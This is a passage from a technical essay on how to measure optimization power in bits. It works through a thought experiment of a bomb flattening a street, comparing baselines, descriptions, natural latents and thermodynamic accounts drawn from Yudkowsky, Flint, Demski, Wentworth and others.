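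A shared cause also weakens the complaint that the score mostly reflects the size of the problem. With twenty houses instead of ten, the blast would score 400 bits if the collapses were independent, but still 20 bits if they shared a cause.

For these reasons, the shared-cause baseline is the more believable model of a street without the bomb. But its scores depend on which other causes it includes. In a city under bombardment, where other bombs might give a street a 1 in 100 chance of destruction each day, the same bomb doing the same damage would score only 6.6 bits. The baseline is also too crude for smaller blasts, because it assumes that either all the houses fall or none do. If you rank outcomes by the number of ruins, a blast that destroys one house scores 20 bits, the same as one that destroys all ten. A realistic baseline would have to mix individual collapses with shared causes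 of different sizes.

### Taking the energy as given

Adam Jermyn objected in 2022 that a bomb works by brute force. One way to build this objection into the baseline is to take the energy release as given and ask only what the bomb did with it.

Altair proposed something similar in a 2023 draft, for an imaginary rocket that carries samples from a barren planet back to Earth. If you knew nothing about the rocket, you could treat the samples as equally likely to be anywhere in a region of space containing both planets. If you knew how much energy the fuel would release, you could treat all the outcomes that release this amount as equally likely. Or you could consider only the orbits that have this energy and pass through the rocket's starting point. Altair concluded that there isn't always a clear, objective baseline, and that the more you assume you know about a system, the less surprising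 any outcome will be.

For the bomb, suppose the district has eight identical streets, and the same amount of energy is certain to be released all at once in one of them, chosen at random. The houses in that street will be flattened. The probability that it is the street in the example is 1/8, so the blast scores 3 bits. All 3 bits come from the location, because the collapse is certain once the energy is released there.

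The rocket would keep much more of its score. Most ways of burning its fuel would leave the samples scattered over the barren planet or adrift in space, so we still need the guidance to explain why they reach Earth. The best reason to use an energy baseline is that it distinguishes having a lot of energy from directing it precisely.

Its main fault is that it assumes the explosion, which is the event that most needs explaining. Explosions of this size don't normally happen in residential streets, and somebody had to bring the energy there and arrange for its release. The choice of eight streets is also arbitrary, since a city with 1,024 streets would give 10 bits for the location.

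The 3 bits are compatible with the 20 bits from a shared cause. Suppose the only shared cause is an explosion that is equally likely to hit any of the eight streets. If each street has a 2⁻²⁰ chance of being hit, the chance that one of them is hit is 8 × 2⁻²⁰ = 2⁻¹⁷. Of the 20 bits, 17 are then for there being an explosion and 3 are for where it happened. Taking the energy as given removes the 17, and taking the street as given removes the other 3.

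Altair's remark about knowledge describes this sequence well, but it doesn't always hold. Learning that the houses are unusually sturdy, for example, makes their collapse more surprising. If each house's chance of collapse fell from 2⁻²⁰ to 2⁻²¹, the bomb's score against independent collapses would rise from 200 bits to 210. Information about the process that flattened the street, such as that there was a bomb and it was about to go off, reliably brings the score towards zero.

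Garrett Baker saw this as a reason to distrust baselines altogether. It seemed odd to him that learning about an agent's inner workings would make its output less optimized, or that an optimization algorithm would stop being one because its programmer knows where it will end up. One reply was that the formula was meant to measure optimization, as length measures an object, and not to define it. Another was that the formula measures how surprised you would be by the outcome if you believed no optimizer was present, whatever you actually believe.

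People often include their own knowledge in the baseline without noticing. *Measuring Optimization Power* observes that we give little credit for a solution our own minds produce without noticeable effort, even if a chimpanzee would find it very hard. We measure such a solution against ordinary human competence, which already includes most of the optimization needed to find it.

### The bomb and the builder

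Changing the baseline can also reverse which outcome scores higher. Suppose a builder turns ten heaps of rubble into ten standing houses. Under the equilibrium baseline, each house has a probability of about 2⁻²⁰ of standing, so the builder scores about 200 bits and the bomb scores almost nothing. Under the baseline with no bomb and independent collapses, the bomb scores 200 bits, and someone who leaves ten intact houses alone scores almost nothing.

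| Baseline | Bits for ten ruins | Bits for ten standing houses |
|---|---|---|
| Every microstate equally likely | 0.00001 | 200 |
| Every pattern equally likely | 10 | 10 |
| No bomb, independent collapses | 200 | 0.00001 |
| No bomb, one shared cause | 20 | 0.000001 |
| Same energy released in one of eight streets | 3 | 0.2 |

The 200s match only because the example uses the same factor of 2²⁰ for two unrelated things. One is how many times more microstates a house has as rubble than standing. The other is how unlikely a house is to collapse in a day. For a real house, the first number would be vastly larger, and the second would depend on the quality of the building and the local geology.

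However, the bomb's baseline is unfair to the builder, who starts with ruins. If we ask what would have happened without each of them, the builder's baseline is rubble that lies there all day. The chance that rubble turns into a house by itself is below 2⁻²⁰, so the builder scores more than 20 bits. Under this rule, bombs and builders both score highly, and only a person who does nothing scores low.

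Someone who feels that the builder steered the street and the bomb didn't must therefore be using a different baseline, which could be the equilibrium baseline or one that takes the energy as given. Under the energy baseline, a builder would keep nearly the whole score, because most ways of releasing a builder's food and fuel on a heap of rubble would produce warm rubble. The bomb would be left with 3 bits. Unlike the equilibrium baseline, the energy baseline doesn't require us to assume that every house fell down long ago.

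### Can you take the bomb away?

To imagine the street without the bomb, you have to know what to leave out. Abram Demski, another agent foundations researcher, argued in December 2023 that this requirement is a serious problem for Yudkowsky's measure. He used one of Yudkowsky's examples, in which a friend drives Yudkowsky to the airport in an unfamiliar city. Yudkowsky can't predict whether the friend will turn left or right at any junction, but he can predict that they will arrive at the airport.

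Yudkowsky can't predict each turn, but he is certain that the friend will arrive because he knows they are trying to reach the airport. A natural baseline has the friend turning at random at every junction, which would hardly ever get them there. To construct it, he has to forget that the friend has a goal while keeping everything else he knows about the city, the car and the roads. Demski accepts that people can often do this, but he doubts that there is a general procedure for it. He suspects that an algorithm would need a component that detects agents, so that it could mark the agent's boundary and forget what was inside. The measure could then be used to confirm that something already identified as an agent is powerful, but not to find the agent.

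Demski and three colleagues ran into a related puzzle in 2022, while trying to connect optimization with expected utility. If a system is optimizing for a target, the target should be likely, so it is unclear in what sense the target is small. One reader suggested measuring its size without the agent. They thought this could work when the agent's presence is only one possibility among several, because the probabilities without the agent are then well defined. But once you take the agent's presence as given, the target is no longer improbable, so by that definition the system no longer counts as optimizing.

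A commenter on Demski's later argument replied that you can sometimes be surprised without first forgetting anything you know. If you climb a hill expecting forest and find a grid of suburban houses, what you expected a moment earlier is already a baseline that leaves out the builders. For a friend whose abilities you know well, the baseline can be what you imagine a typical person would have done in the same situation. Demski agreed that people make such comparisons and get meaningful results, but he still doubted that anyone could turn them into satisfying mathematics without first having a way to detect agents.

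Demski's own proposal avoids the artificial baseline by using the observer's honest beliefs. Roughly, you see someone as pursuing a goal if, supposing you wanted to achieve that goal, learning their choice would lead you to make the same one. For example, a passenger sees the driver as trying to reach the airport if a passenger who wanted to get there would choose to turn left after learning that the driver had chosen left. This test gives a yes or no, not a number of bits for the bomb, although Demski suggests ranking agents by whose choice you would still follow after learning someone else's.

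Demski's objection is much weaker for the bomb than for the driver. A bomb is a compact object separate from the houses, so you can imagine an inert object of the same size and weight in its place. You can do this without knowing whether the bomb is an agent, because you have already decided which object to ask about. Even some natural processes are harder to remove. Altair's draft also describes space probes that land on a planet and roll to the bottom of a crater. To imagine the planet without the crater, you have to choose another landscape, and the probes' score depends on your choice.

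Even with the bomb removed, the score depends on what else could flatten the street. If the bomber has a second bomb ready that works half the time, the street has an even chance of being flattened anyway, and the first bomb scores one bit. If you remove the bomber as well, the score goes back up to 20 bits or 200. The same problem arises if a demolition crew is due to clear the street that afternoon. Backups like these have long troubled philosophers who define a cause as something without which the effect wouldn't have happened.

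That the bomb is easy to remove also doesn't help with Wentworth's task of inferring a system's internal structure from its effects. An observer who doesn't know where the agents are would have to remove one object after another and see what changed. A dam above the street would score very high on this test. If a flood without the dam would leave all ten houses standing with a probability of only 2⁻²⁰, the dam scores 20 bits for keeping them up.

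## Which features of the world are counted

A surveyor might list the condition of every house on the street, while a news report might mention only that there was damage. Both descriptions would be true, but the same blast scores very differently under them. To isolate this effect, we keep one baseline and vary only the features we record. The baseline is the street without the bomb, where each house independently has a 2⁻²⁰ chance of collapsing that day.

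If we record every house, the blast scores 200 bits, as before. If we record only whether any house collapsed, "yes" has a probability of about 10 × 2⁻²⁰, and the score is 16.7 bits. The other 183.3 bits measure how unlikely ten collapses are on a day with at least one.

| Feature | Value after the blast | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Condition of every house | All ten are rubble | 200 |
| Number of ruins | Ten | 200 |
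| Whether at least five houses are rubble | Yes | 92 |
| Condition of one particular house | Rubble | 20 |
| Whether any house is rubble | Yes | 16.7 |
| Whether the number of ruins is odd or even | Even | 0.00001 |
| Whether the moon is up | Same as without the bomb | 0 |

The definitions allow the odd-or-even row, even though it looks like a trick. *Introduction to abstract entropy* notes that in theory any set of microstates could be a macrostate, such as those in which a box holds an even number of balls. Whether the number is even is a real bit of information, although it isn't located anywhere in particular and removing any one ball flips it. On the street, the number of ruined houses goes from zero to ten, both even, so this description misses the destruction of every house.

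The last row needs a small change in what we measure. If the moon is up half the time, seeing it carries one bit of surprise, but the blast didn't cause any of that. We therefore use the relative entropy of the results with the bomb from the baseline, which measures how far the bomb shifts the probabilities. It equals the usual score for a result when the blast makes that result certain, and it is zero when the blast doesn't change the probabilities.

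The description matters even more if it also sets the baseline. Suppose the surveyor sorts each house into one of eight conditions, from intact to flattened, and treats them as equally likely. "Flattened" scores 3 bits per house and 30 for the street, compared with 10 for the street when there were two equally likely conditions. "Damaged in any of seven ways" has a probability of 7/8 per house and scores only 1.9 bits for the street. Formulas for measuring optimization don't determine which list of conditions to use. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 review of such formulas, starts from a set of outcomes and a default distribution over them, so somebody has to choose the description first.

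### What merging states can do to a score

A mathematical result called the *data-processing inequality* limits how far a change of description can move the score. Take two distributions over detailed states of the street, P with the bomb and Q for the baseline. Merge some of the states and add up their probabilities to get two coarser distributions, P′ and Q′. Writing D for the relative entropy of the first distribution from the second, the inequality is

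D(P′ ‖ Q′) ≤ D(P ‖ Q)

Merging states either lowers the relative entropy from a baseline or leaves it unchanged. The relative entropy before merging is the sum of two parts. The first is the relative entropy between the distributions over the merged groups. The second measures how differently P and Q spread their probability among the states inside each group, averaged over the groups. Merging removes the second part, which can't be negative.

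Suppose an ordinary collapse is equally likely to leave a house's debris in any of its 2³⁰ arrangements, but the blast throws everything outward and can produce only half of them. Recording exactly where the debris lies then gives 21 bits per house, or 210 for the street. Of these, 200 come from the houses being rubble and 10 from how the rubble is arranged. If the blast scattered debris just as an ordinary collapse does, the total would be 200 bits with or without the exact positions.

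A target region has the same baseline probability in every description detailed enough to express it. For "all ten are rubble", that probability is 2⁻²⁰⁰. A coarser description requires a larger region, such as "at least one is rubble", which is at least as probable.

With a fixed baseline over microstates, nobody can inflate the blast's relative entropy by lumping states together. The maximum is the figure for the microstates, which is 210 bits in the debris example. The exact position of each fragment adds nothing to that figure, because the bomb didn't make the arrangement that occurred any more likely than the others it could have produced. But someone could still play down the damage by reporting only that the number of ruins is even.

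Merging conditions can raise the score if each new description brings its own equal probabilities. If the baseline makes all eight conditions equally likely, and the blast damages every house but is equally likely to leave it in any of the seven damaged conditions, the relative entropy for the street is 1.9 bits. Merging those seven into one condition called "damaged", with their combined baseline probability of 7/8, leaves the score at 1.9. But treating "intact" and "damaged" as equally likely gives 10 bits. Only the description seems to have changed, but the baseline probability of damage has also fallen from 7/8 to 1/2. That change accounts for the extra 8.1 bits, so the result doesn't violate the inequality.

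### Dummy dimensions

Definitions that compare the sizes of sets without stating a baseline have the same problem. In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Alex Flint describes an optimizing system as one that tends to evolve from a broad set of starting states, its *basin of attraction*, into a narrow set of target configurations, even when something disturbs it. A natural measure of the system's strength is how much smaller the target is than the basin.

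A reader of the essay objected that anyone can enlarge the basin by adding any number of dummy dimensions to the description of a system and stipulating that they all reset to zero after every time step. The dummies can start at any value, so each one makes the basin larger, while the target stays the same size. For example, you could add 1,000 imaginary switches to the street, each of which may start on or off but always ends up off. The street's score would rise by 1,000 bits, whether or not a bomb went off. The reader also gave a less extreme example, a program that repeatedly sets a variable to zero. Its score grows with the size of the variable, as does the score of the program that prints the smallest number it can.

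Another reader asked about a metal bar, whose temperature evens out from almost any starting pattern. Suppose we divide the bar into ten segments and assign each segment one of ten temperature levels. Only 10 of the 10¹⁰ patterns are uniform, so a bar that evens out scores 29.9 bits. With twenty segments, it scores 63.1. If we instead count the microstates with the bar's total energy, nearly all of them look uniform, and the score is practically zero. The high scores come from giving every temperature pattern the same weight, however many microstates it contains.

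In infinite spaces, even "smaller" is hard to define. *Motivations for the Definition of an Optimisation Space* gives the example of an algorithm that can start from any positive number and ends near the square root it is computing. The interval around the answer contains as many numbers as the whole starting set, because the two can be paired off one to one. A probability baseline avoids this problem, because an interval can have a small probability however many points it contains.

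The reader who raised the dummy dimensions suggested using Occam's razor to choose the configuration space, but expected the result would still depend on the observer's prior assumptions. Ideally, any two observers' results would differ by at most a constant, as measurements of Kolmogorov complexity do when you change programming language. The reader thought this might well be impossible.

Subtracting the length of the description removed the false 300 bits from the debris, but that correction is far too small here. "Add a million switches that always reset to off" takes perhaps a few hundred bits to write down and adds a million bits to the score. Requiring the simplest space that predicts everything else equally well works better, because nothing on the street depends on the imaginary switches and you can delete them without losing accuracy. But then someone has to decide what the description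 must predict. If it doesn't have to predict anything, the simplest space has a single state, and every system scores zero.

A realistic baseline deals with imaginary switches more directly. Switches that exist only on paper are off with probability 1, with or without the bomb, so they contribute nothing. If the switches are real and something resets them, the bits are real too, and thermodynamics requires the resetting to give off waste heat. The question is then whether the switches are a feature worth counting.

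Flint's definition doesn't specify which features to count. It allows for systems that converge along some dimensions but not others, such as a ball that rolls to the bottom of a long valley but may stop anywhere along it. The blast is another example, because it leaves all ten houses in the same condition but scatters their bricks. Flint didn't know whether the mathematics of dynamical systems covers such cases, and a reviewer replied that it routinely does. But the mathematics doesn't determine whether to look at the houses or the bricks, and researchers have proposed several rules for choosing.

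### What an observer can measure

The simplest rule is to count whatever the observer can measure. In *What Is a Macrostate?*, Shalizi and Moore attribute to Edwin Jaynes the view that entropy is purely subjective and measures how little someone knows about a system's molecules. On that view, the surveyor and the newsreader should get different numbers because they know different things.

Šafránek, Aguirre and colleagues (2021), in *A brief introduction to observational entropy*, describe a quantity that works this way. A measurement sorts microstates into macrostates. If pᵢ is the probability of finding the system in macrostate i, and Vᵢ is the number of microstates in it, then

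observational entropy = −Σ pᵢ log₂ (pᵢ ÷ Vᵢ)

Observational entropy is the uncertainty about which macrostate the measurement will find, plus the average uncertainty about the microstate remaining afterwards. It also equals the logarithm of the total number of microstates minus the relative entropy from a baseline in which every microstate is equally likely. By the data-processing inequality, each further measurement can lower observational entropy but never raise it. If a street is certain to be flat, checking every house leaves 2³⁰⁰ possible microstates, so its observational entropy is 300 bits, within 0.00001 bits of the maximum.

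*Unification of observational entropy with maximum entropy principles* (Schindler, Strasberg and colleagues, 2025) makes the baseline a separate choice. The baseline is the state with the highest entropy that satisfies known constraints, such as the system's average energy. The paper defines entropy as the baseline's entropy minus the relative entropy that a measurement reveals between the baseline and the system's actual state. Each macrostate's effective size is proportional to its baseline probability. If these sizes are all equal, the formula reduces, apart from a constant, to the ordinary entropy of the measurement's results. Counting macrostates afresh, with equal weight for each, is therefore correct only if they are equally probable beforehand.

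Schindler and colleagues use a box of gas in a gravitational field to show why the choice of baseline matters. If you count every microstate, more of them have the gas spread evenly through the box than gathered near the bottom. If you count only those with the energy the gas actually has, most have the gas gathered near the bottom, which is where it ends up. Changing the baseline changes which macrostate counts as large, even though the measurement is the same.

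However, this framework doesn't work with every baseline. The no-bomb baseline for the street has an entropy of about 100 bits. Subtracting the blast's 200 bits of relative entropy gives minus 100 bits, which is impossible for a system with a finite number of microstates. The formula holds only if the system satisfies the constraint that defines the baseline, and a flattened street violates the constraint that houses nearly always stand. The 200 bits still measure how far the bomb shifted the probabilities, but they aren't the difference between two entropies of the street.

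What an observer can measure is easy to check, but the resulting score depends on the observer's equipment. A satellite that shows the street as a single pixel might reveal only that something fell, scoring 16.7 bits, while a drone would show every house, scoring 200. Shalizi and Moore object to treating physical quantities as purely subjective, because an ice cube would then melt when someone became ignorant enough about it. Likewise, the houses fall whether or not anyone tracks the bricks.

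### What predicts its own future

Shalizi and Moore propose starting with what the observer can measure and wants to know about, and letting the physics determine the rest. If the current values of these features don't predict their future as well as their whole history would, the observer adds what is missing. If a distinction makes no difference to the predictions, the observer drops it. Formally, two histories of observations belong to the same *causal state* if they give the same probabilities for all later observations. Shalizi and Moore identify macrostates with these causal states, because no coarser grouping of histories predicts as well.

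Adding or dropping a feature can improve a description. A magnet's response to a magnetic field depends on the fields it was exposed to before, but you don't need that history if you also measure its present magnetization. In liquid crystals, the rod-shaped molecules look the same when turned end to end, so recording which way a molecule's "head" points only adds noise.

A weak blast might leave some houses on the street standing but cracked, and these would be more likely to collapse later. To predict which houses will still be standing, the observer therefore needs to record how damaged each one is, not just whether it is standing or rubble. Rubble stays rubble however the bricks lie, so an observer who only wants to know which houses are standing can ignore the positions of the bricks, even if long descriptions aren't penalized.

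The rule also excludes the odd-or-even description. An even number of ruins could be zero, with ten houses that may still fall, or ten, with none left. Someone who recorded only odd or even each day could predict better by counting how often the record had changed, which is nearly the same as counting the ruins.

However, the rule allows both a record of every house and a record of only whether any house has collapsed. If nobody rebuilds, a "yes" in the second record stays a "yes", and a "no" has the same small chance of changing each day. Either record can therefore be used to predict its own future, but the blast measures 200 bits in the first and 16.7 in the second. Shalizi and Moore accept that several levels of description can be valid for one system, because different levels suit different questions.

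They do offer a way to compare levels, by asking what share of the information in a description helps predict its future. For a cubic centimetre of argon, they calculate that the internal energy carries 33.3 bits, of which 28.9 (87 percent) help predict its value a millisecond later. The microstate carries 6.6 × 10²⁰ bits, but only about half of them help predict the microstate a nanosecond later.

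Which features count depends on the time between observations. Shalizi and Moore point out that if you measure the pressure and energy of a litre of gas once a year, one year's values don't help you predict the next year's. Similarly, the air pressure around a blast helps predict what happens in the next second, but not which houses will be standing next week.

### What reaches distant places

Wentworth's conjecture is about systems that steer things far away, so another option is to count the features that carry information over a distance. His post *The Telephone Theorem* compares the world to the game in which players whisper a message down a line. It uses *mutual information*, the number of bits that one variable provides about another. As a message passes through successive layers of the world, its mutual information with the original can't rise, by another form of the data-processing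 inequality. It can't fall below zero either, so it must eventually level off. From then on, each layer passes on practically all the information about the original that it receives.

Wentworth shows that perfect transmission requires a *deterministic constraint*, meaning that some quantity you can calculate from one layer always equals a quantity you can calculate from the next. For a sealed box of gas, the layers are successive moments, and the constraints are that the energy, the volume and the number of molecules stay the same. All other information about the molecules is eventually lost. The constraint only has to become exact in the long run. If you cut two copies of a piece of string, then two copies of each copy, and so on, every cut adds an error. But the average length changes less and less from one generation to the next, so it preserves some information about the original.

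An idealized blast shows how few details may survive. In a textbook solution from the 1940s, associated with Geoffrey Taylor, John von Neumann and Leonid Sedov, an amount of energy E appears suddenly at a point in still air of density ρ. After a time t, the blast wave has a radius of about

R ≈ (E t² ÷ ρ)^(1/5)

with a constant close to 1 for ordinary air. The formula follows almost entirely from the units, because no other combination of these three quantities gives a length. To make the wave twice as wide at a given moment, you need 32 times the energy. The shape and material of the source don't appear at all. In this solution, the total energy carried by the wave stays the same as it spreads, so energy acts as the constraint between one layer and the next.

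The solution applies only when the wave is much larger than its source and its pressure is far above that of the surrounding air. Further out, normal air pressure also matters, and the wave weakens into sound. Air absorbs energy from the wave, and buildings and hills obstruct it. But under simple conditions, a few quantities still largely determine the wave that arrives.

If we describe the blast by its energy, the houses add nothing to its score, because they are all certain to fall once the energy is released. If a release of at least this size has a 2⁻²⁰ chance of happening on the street each day, the blast scores 20 bits, as it did under the shared-cause baseline.

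One reader of *The Telephone Theorem* found its mathematics close to tautological, because information can't go on being lost forever, and the probabilities of the original message given a layer's contents obviously include everything the layer reveals about the message. The reader also saw no general method for finding the conserved quantities. This matters little for a blast, where physics already tells us that energy is conserved, but it would be a serious gap for a system nobody understands well.

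Wentworth and Lorell's approach in *Natural Latents* (2025) doesn't need a chain of layers. They look for a quantity, which they call a *natural latent*, that meets two conditions across several parts of the world. Once you know the quantity, observing one part gives you no further information about the others, and you can work out the quantity from any single part. One example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium, which you can measure in any chunk of the gas and which accounts for everything that distant chunks have in common. *What is it that makes the concept of “pencil” a good abstraction?* gives the example of a gear. Its overall rotation is visible in many places, but the small vibrations in one part are unrelated to those in another.

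Natural latents have the advantage of not depending on one person's way of thinking. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two parts of the world, and each uses a hidden variable to explain how the parts are related. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice is guaranteed to be able to calculate her variable from Bob's, whichever one he chose, if and only if hers is a natural latent. The result holds approximately when the two conditions hold approximately.

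We can apply this test to the ten houses. If they collapse only together, "has the street collapsed?" is an exact natural latent, because you can answer it by looking at any one house, and you then learn nothing more from the others. The blast scores 20 bits. If the houses collapse independently, as in the baseline that gives the list of houses its 200 bits, you can't learn anything about one house from another. The only quantity you can work out from each house separately is then a constant, so the street has no interesting natural latent and the blast scores zero. Under this rule, we can't fix the baseline and then choose a description freely, because the connections between houses in the baseline determine the description.

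Distance also doesn't determine a single description, because different information travels in different directions. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a 2022 podcast interview, the host Daniel Filan imagines a house with two directional antennas, one transmitting a television programme and the other the heart rates of the people inside. Wentworth agrees that the useful abstractions can differ by direction. A blast similarly sends sound through the air and tremors through the ground, and anyone with a clear view can see the street. You might estimate the blast's energy with a distant microphone, while a photograph would show which houses are standing.

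### What somebody cares about

Yudkowsky's measure starts from an agent's preferences, which suggests counting the features that matter to that agent. *Measuring Optimization Power* describes a switch that determines whether the world is saved. Forcing the switch into the right position has a physical side effect, such as emitting a photon, but nobody cares what happens to the photon. Yudkowsky therefore measures success only on the variables we care about and leaves out the residual ones.

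For the blast, this gives each person a different score. Someone who wants the whole street gone would count 200 bits under the baseline of independent collapses. Someone who wants only one particular house gone would count 20, and someone interested only in a tree that the blast doesn't affect would count zero. These differences are appropriate if the aim is to measure how well the result serves somebody's purposes.

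The rule is less helpful if we want to know whether the bomb itself is steering anything. The bomb has no preferences, so we have to use somebody else's, and the score depends on which ones we choose. The rule also doesn't stop people from choosing their target once the explosion has happened.

In the AXRP interview, Wentworth suggests that human preferences are much less arbitrary than this, since people care about things like windows and trees and have little interest in fluctuations of quantum fields. If the features people care about are mostly the ones that carry information over a distance, the two rules will often agree. They agree only partly about the blast, because the sound that reaches a distant town depends mainly on the blast's energy, while the residents care about which houses are standing. News of the houses reaches the town too, but mostly because people who care about them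 take photographs or make phone calls.

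## Why entropy makes destruction look like a large target

The strongest argument that an explosion doesn't steer toward anything comes from counting every microstate equally, including those that differ only in how the dust lies, which few people care about. Nearly all the microstates that the street's matter could be in are ruins, so a process that ends in ruins rules out only a tiny fraction of them. Rischel gave a short version of this argument in reply to the bomb example. Flint had made much the same point about the whole universe two years before he suggested the bomb.

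### Flint's universe

In *The ground of optimization*, Flint tests whether a complete physical system, rather than an agent acting on its surroundings, moves from a broad basin of attraction to a narrow target despite disturbances. A sealed chamber containing builders, food, materials and a blueprint passes, because if you remove some walls at night, the builders replace them the next day and still finish the house. Balls rolling around a billiard table fail, because nudging one changes where they come to rest. A bottle cap also fails, because the water molecules it keeps in the bottle were there to begin with, so the target is no smaller than the basin.

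If we seal the street in the same way, with a bomb set to go off at noon, all ten houses will be rubble in the afternoon even if someone moves furniture, knocks down a wall or adds a porch that morning. The blast therefore has the robustness that Flint asks for, as long as nobody tampers with the bomb. If we record only which houses are standing, it also has a small target, because all 1,024 starting patterns lead to the same final pattern.

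A reviewer of the essay thought the definition was too broad for this kind of reason. Mathematicians call such a target an *attractor*, and the reviewer thought the clause about disturbances added nothing, since a disturbance that leaves the system inside the basin can't change where it ends up. The definition would then cover spreading bacteria, runaway global warming and a bubble of more stable vacuum that expands through space after a particle accelerator accident. That last case is hard to distinguish from an explosion. The reviewer wanted the definition of an agent to include learning, meaning that the agent can steer many different worlds without knowing in advance which one it is in.

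Flint does exclude one kind of destruction because its target is too large. The universe moves towards *maximum entropy*, a nearly uniform haze of particles. If this haze is the target and all possible arrangements of matter and energy are the basin, then the target covers nearly the whole basin, leaving out only the rare arrangements that contain structures like stars and galaxies. Flint concludes that the universe is not an optimizing system, or is at best an extremely weak one.

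The same is true of the street. The description "all ten are rubble" covers 99.999 percent of its microstates, so the blast scored almost nothing against the sealed-street baseline.

The reader who asked Flint about the metal bar disputed his treatment of the universe. The reader argued that if you count macrostates, the target is tiny, perhaps a single state of uniform temperature, and the universe is an extremely powerful optimizer that takes almost forever. The target is the same size as the basin if you count microstates instead, because any one low-entropy microstate is as likely as any other microstate, and nothing pushes the universe out of it. The reader preferred to count macrostates because people care about them and use them to divide up the world. But then almost every closed system would count as an optimizer because of the second law of thermodynamics, by which the total entropy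 of an isolated system doesn't fall.

### Why nothing narrows at the finest level

The argument that an explosion doesn't hit a small target gets stronger if you follow individual microstates. In classical mechanics, a microstate consists of the position and momentum of every particle, six numbers for each. Physicists treat all these numbers as the coordinates of a single point in a space with very many dimensions, called *phase space*. If you know a system's state only roughly, its possible microstates fill a region of that space. By *Liouville's theorem*, the volume of this region stays constant in a closed system, even if the region stretches and bends into thin threads.

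*Liouville's theorem and the second law* gives a short proof for a single particle moving along a line. Call its position q, its momentum p and its energy H. The laws of mechanics make q change at the rate ∂H/∂p and p at the rate −∂H/∂q. Take a tiny rectangle of possible microstates with sides dq and dp. Its corners move at slightly different rates, so the sides grow or shrink:

- proportional growth rate of dq = ∂²H/∂q∂p
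- proportional growth rate of dp = −∂²H/∂p∂q

The two rates cancel, so the rectangle's height shrinks in proportion as its width grows, and its area stays the same. The same reasoning works in any number of dimensions. Similarly, in quantum mechanics, different states of a closed system never evolve into the same state.

Suppose we need to track only the microstates of the houses on the street. An intact street can be in any of 2¹⁰⁰ microstates. Each leads to a different microstate after the blast, so the flattened street is also in one of 2¹⁰⁰, scattered among the 2³⁰⁰ microstates in which all ten houses are rubble. Someone who could follow every particle would have 100 bits of uncertainty both before and after the blast. Entropy rises by 200 bits only if we describe the result simply as ten heaps of rubble.

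At the level of individual microstates, a bomb, a builder sealed in with a heap of bricks, and an empty street where nothing happens all score zero, because none of them narrows the set of possible states. A measure that gives every closed system the same score can't be what people mean by steering, so counting microstates becomes informative only once we group them.

Grouping microstates by description produces a real asymmetry. *Jaynes on Entropy* concludes that a process can reliably turn anything that fits description A into something that fits description B only if B covers at least as much phase space as A. "Ten intact houses" covers 2¹⁰⁰ microstates and "ten ruins" covers 2³⁰⁰, so this condition doesn't prevent a bomb from reliably turning the houses into ruins. At most one in 2²⁰⁰ of the ruined microstates could turn back into ten intact houses if nothing else changed, so a builder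 has to change something else too.

This puts reliability and a small target, the two halves of Wentworth's premise, in tension. In a closed system where we count microstates, a target that is reliably hit must be at least as large as the set of starting points. Destruction is reliable partly because its target is so large. A blast can throw bricks almost anywhere and still leave a ruin, while building a house requires putting them in particular places.

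### An outside power source and a time limit

One reader of Flint's essay objected that no closed physical system meets the definition, because the target can never be smaller than the basin. The reader's example was a closed system of dirt, air and fungal spores. If a growing tree is an optimizing system, a growing mushroom should be one too, but there are vastly more ways to arrange the atoms into a grown mushroom than into dirt that still holds the nutrients for growing one.

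Flint had seen part of this problem when he observed that every sealed system eventually uses up its power and decays into a uniform mixture, so in one sense there are no optimizing systems. He didn't consider this very serious, since people describe how a thermostat keeps a house warm without mentioning that the universe will end. As possible refinements, he suggested assuming an outside power source or asking only whether the system tends towards its target up to some time T.

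The time limit resolves the worry that nothing lasts, but not the mushroom objection, because entropy is already rising while the mushroom grows. It also doesn't exclude the bomb, which flattens the street well before any reasonable deadline.

The power source is more promising. Another reader pointed out that the system also needs somewhere outside to put its entropy, so a system that narrows its own possibilities by X bits must export at least X bits. On this accounting, builders who turn ten heaps of rubble into ten houses reduce the number of possible microstates from 2³⁰⁰ to 2¹⁰⁰ and must export at least 200 bits. A blast increases the number of possible arrangements even if all its heat leaves the street, because scattered debris can be arranged in far more ways than the houses could.

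This is the most convincing version of the entropy argument because it no longer treats the bomb and the builder alike. But it still depends on counting the ways the bricks can lie. If we record only which houses are standing, the bomb also narrows the range of states the street can end up in.

### Where the entropy goes

In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky also uses the example of the switch and the photon to reconcile optimization with the second law. If you don't know whether the switch is at 0 or 1 and you force it to 1, its two possible states become one, and the photon carries the bit of entropy away as waste heat. Total entropy hasn't fallen, but the world has become more orderly relative to what you care about.

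Yudkowsky thinks that most of what living things do is move entropy into variables that don't matter to them. This works only because some variables matter to them more than others. An agent that cared as much about the exact state of every photon as about the switch would gain nothing by moving entropy from the switch to the photons. He argues that the second law would make optimization impossible for such an agent.

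Heat isn't the only place to put the entropy. Daniel C, in *Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization* (December 2025), starts from the reversibility of physics, which prevents many microstates of the whole world from converging on one. An agent can only narrow part of the world, and Daniel C finds three ways to do it:

- The agent can release waste heat into its surroundings.
- It can measure the part it wants to narrow and store the result. This is how *Maxwell's demon* works, an imaginary creature that sorts gas molecules by opening and closing a tiny door. The gas becomes more orderly while the demon's memory fills up with a record of where the molecules were.
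- It can use information it already has. If a note records whether Yudkowsky's switch is at 0 or 1, the switch and note together have two possible states. Moving the switch to 1 and leaving the note alone still leaves two, so no entropy has to go anywhere else.

The bomb keeps no record of how the street was before the blast. Suppose the street could have been in any of its 1,024 patterns. Afterwards the list of standing houses no longer shows which pattern it was, but because physics is reversible, that information still exists, spread through the debris, the air and the heat. The bomb has narrowed the condition of the houses by the first method, as a builder with no plan of the site might. Yudkowsky's solution therefore applies to the bomb as well as the builder, since it requires only that somebody cares whether the houses are standing and doesn't care where the heat goes.

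The amounts of entropy involved are very unequal. When heat flows into surroundings at a fixed temperature, their entropy rises by the energy divided by the temperature, and dividing by 9.57 × 10⁻²⁴ joules per kelvin converts this to bits. For one megajoule at 300 kelvin, or 27 degrees Celsius:

10⁶ ÷ 300 ÷ (9.57 × 10⁻²⁴) ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁶ bits

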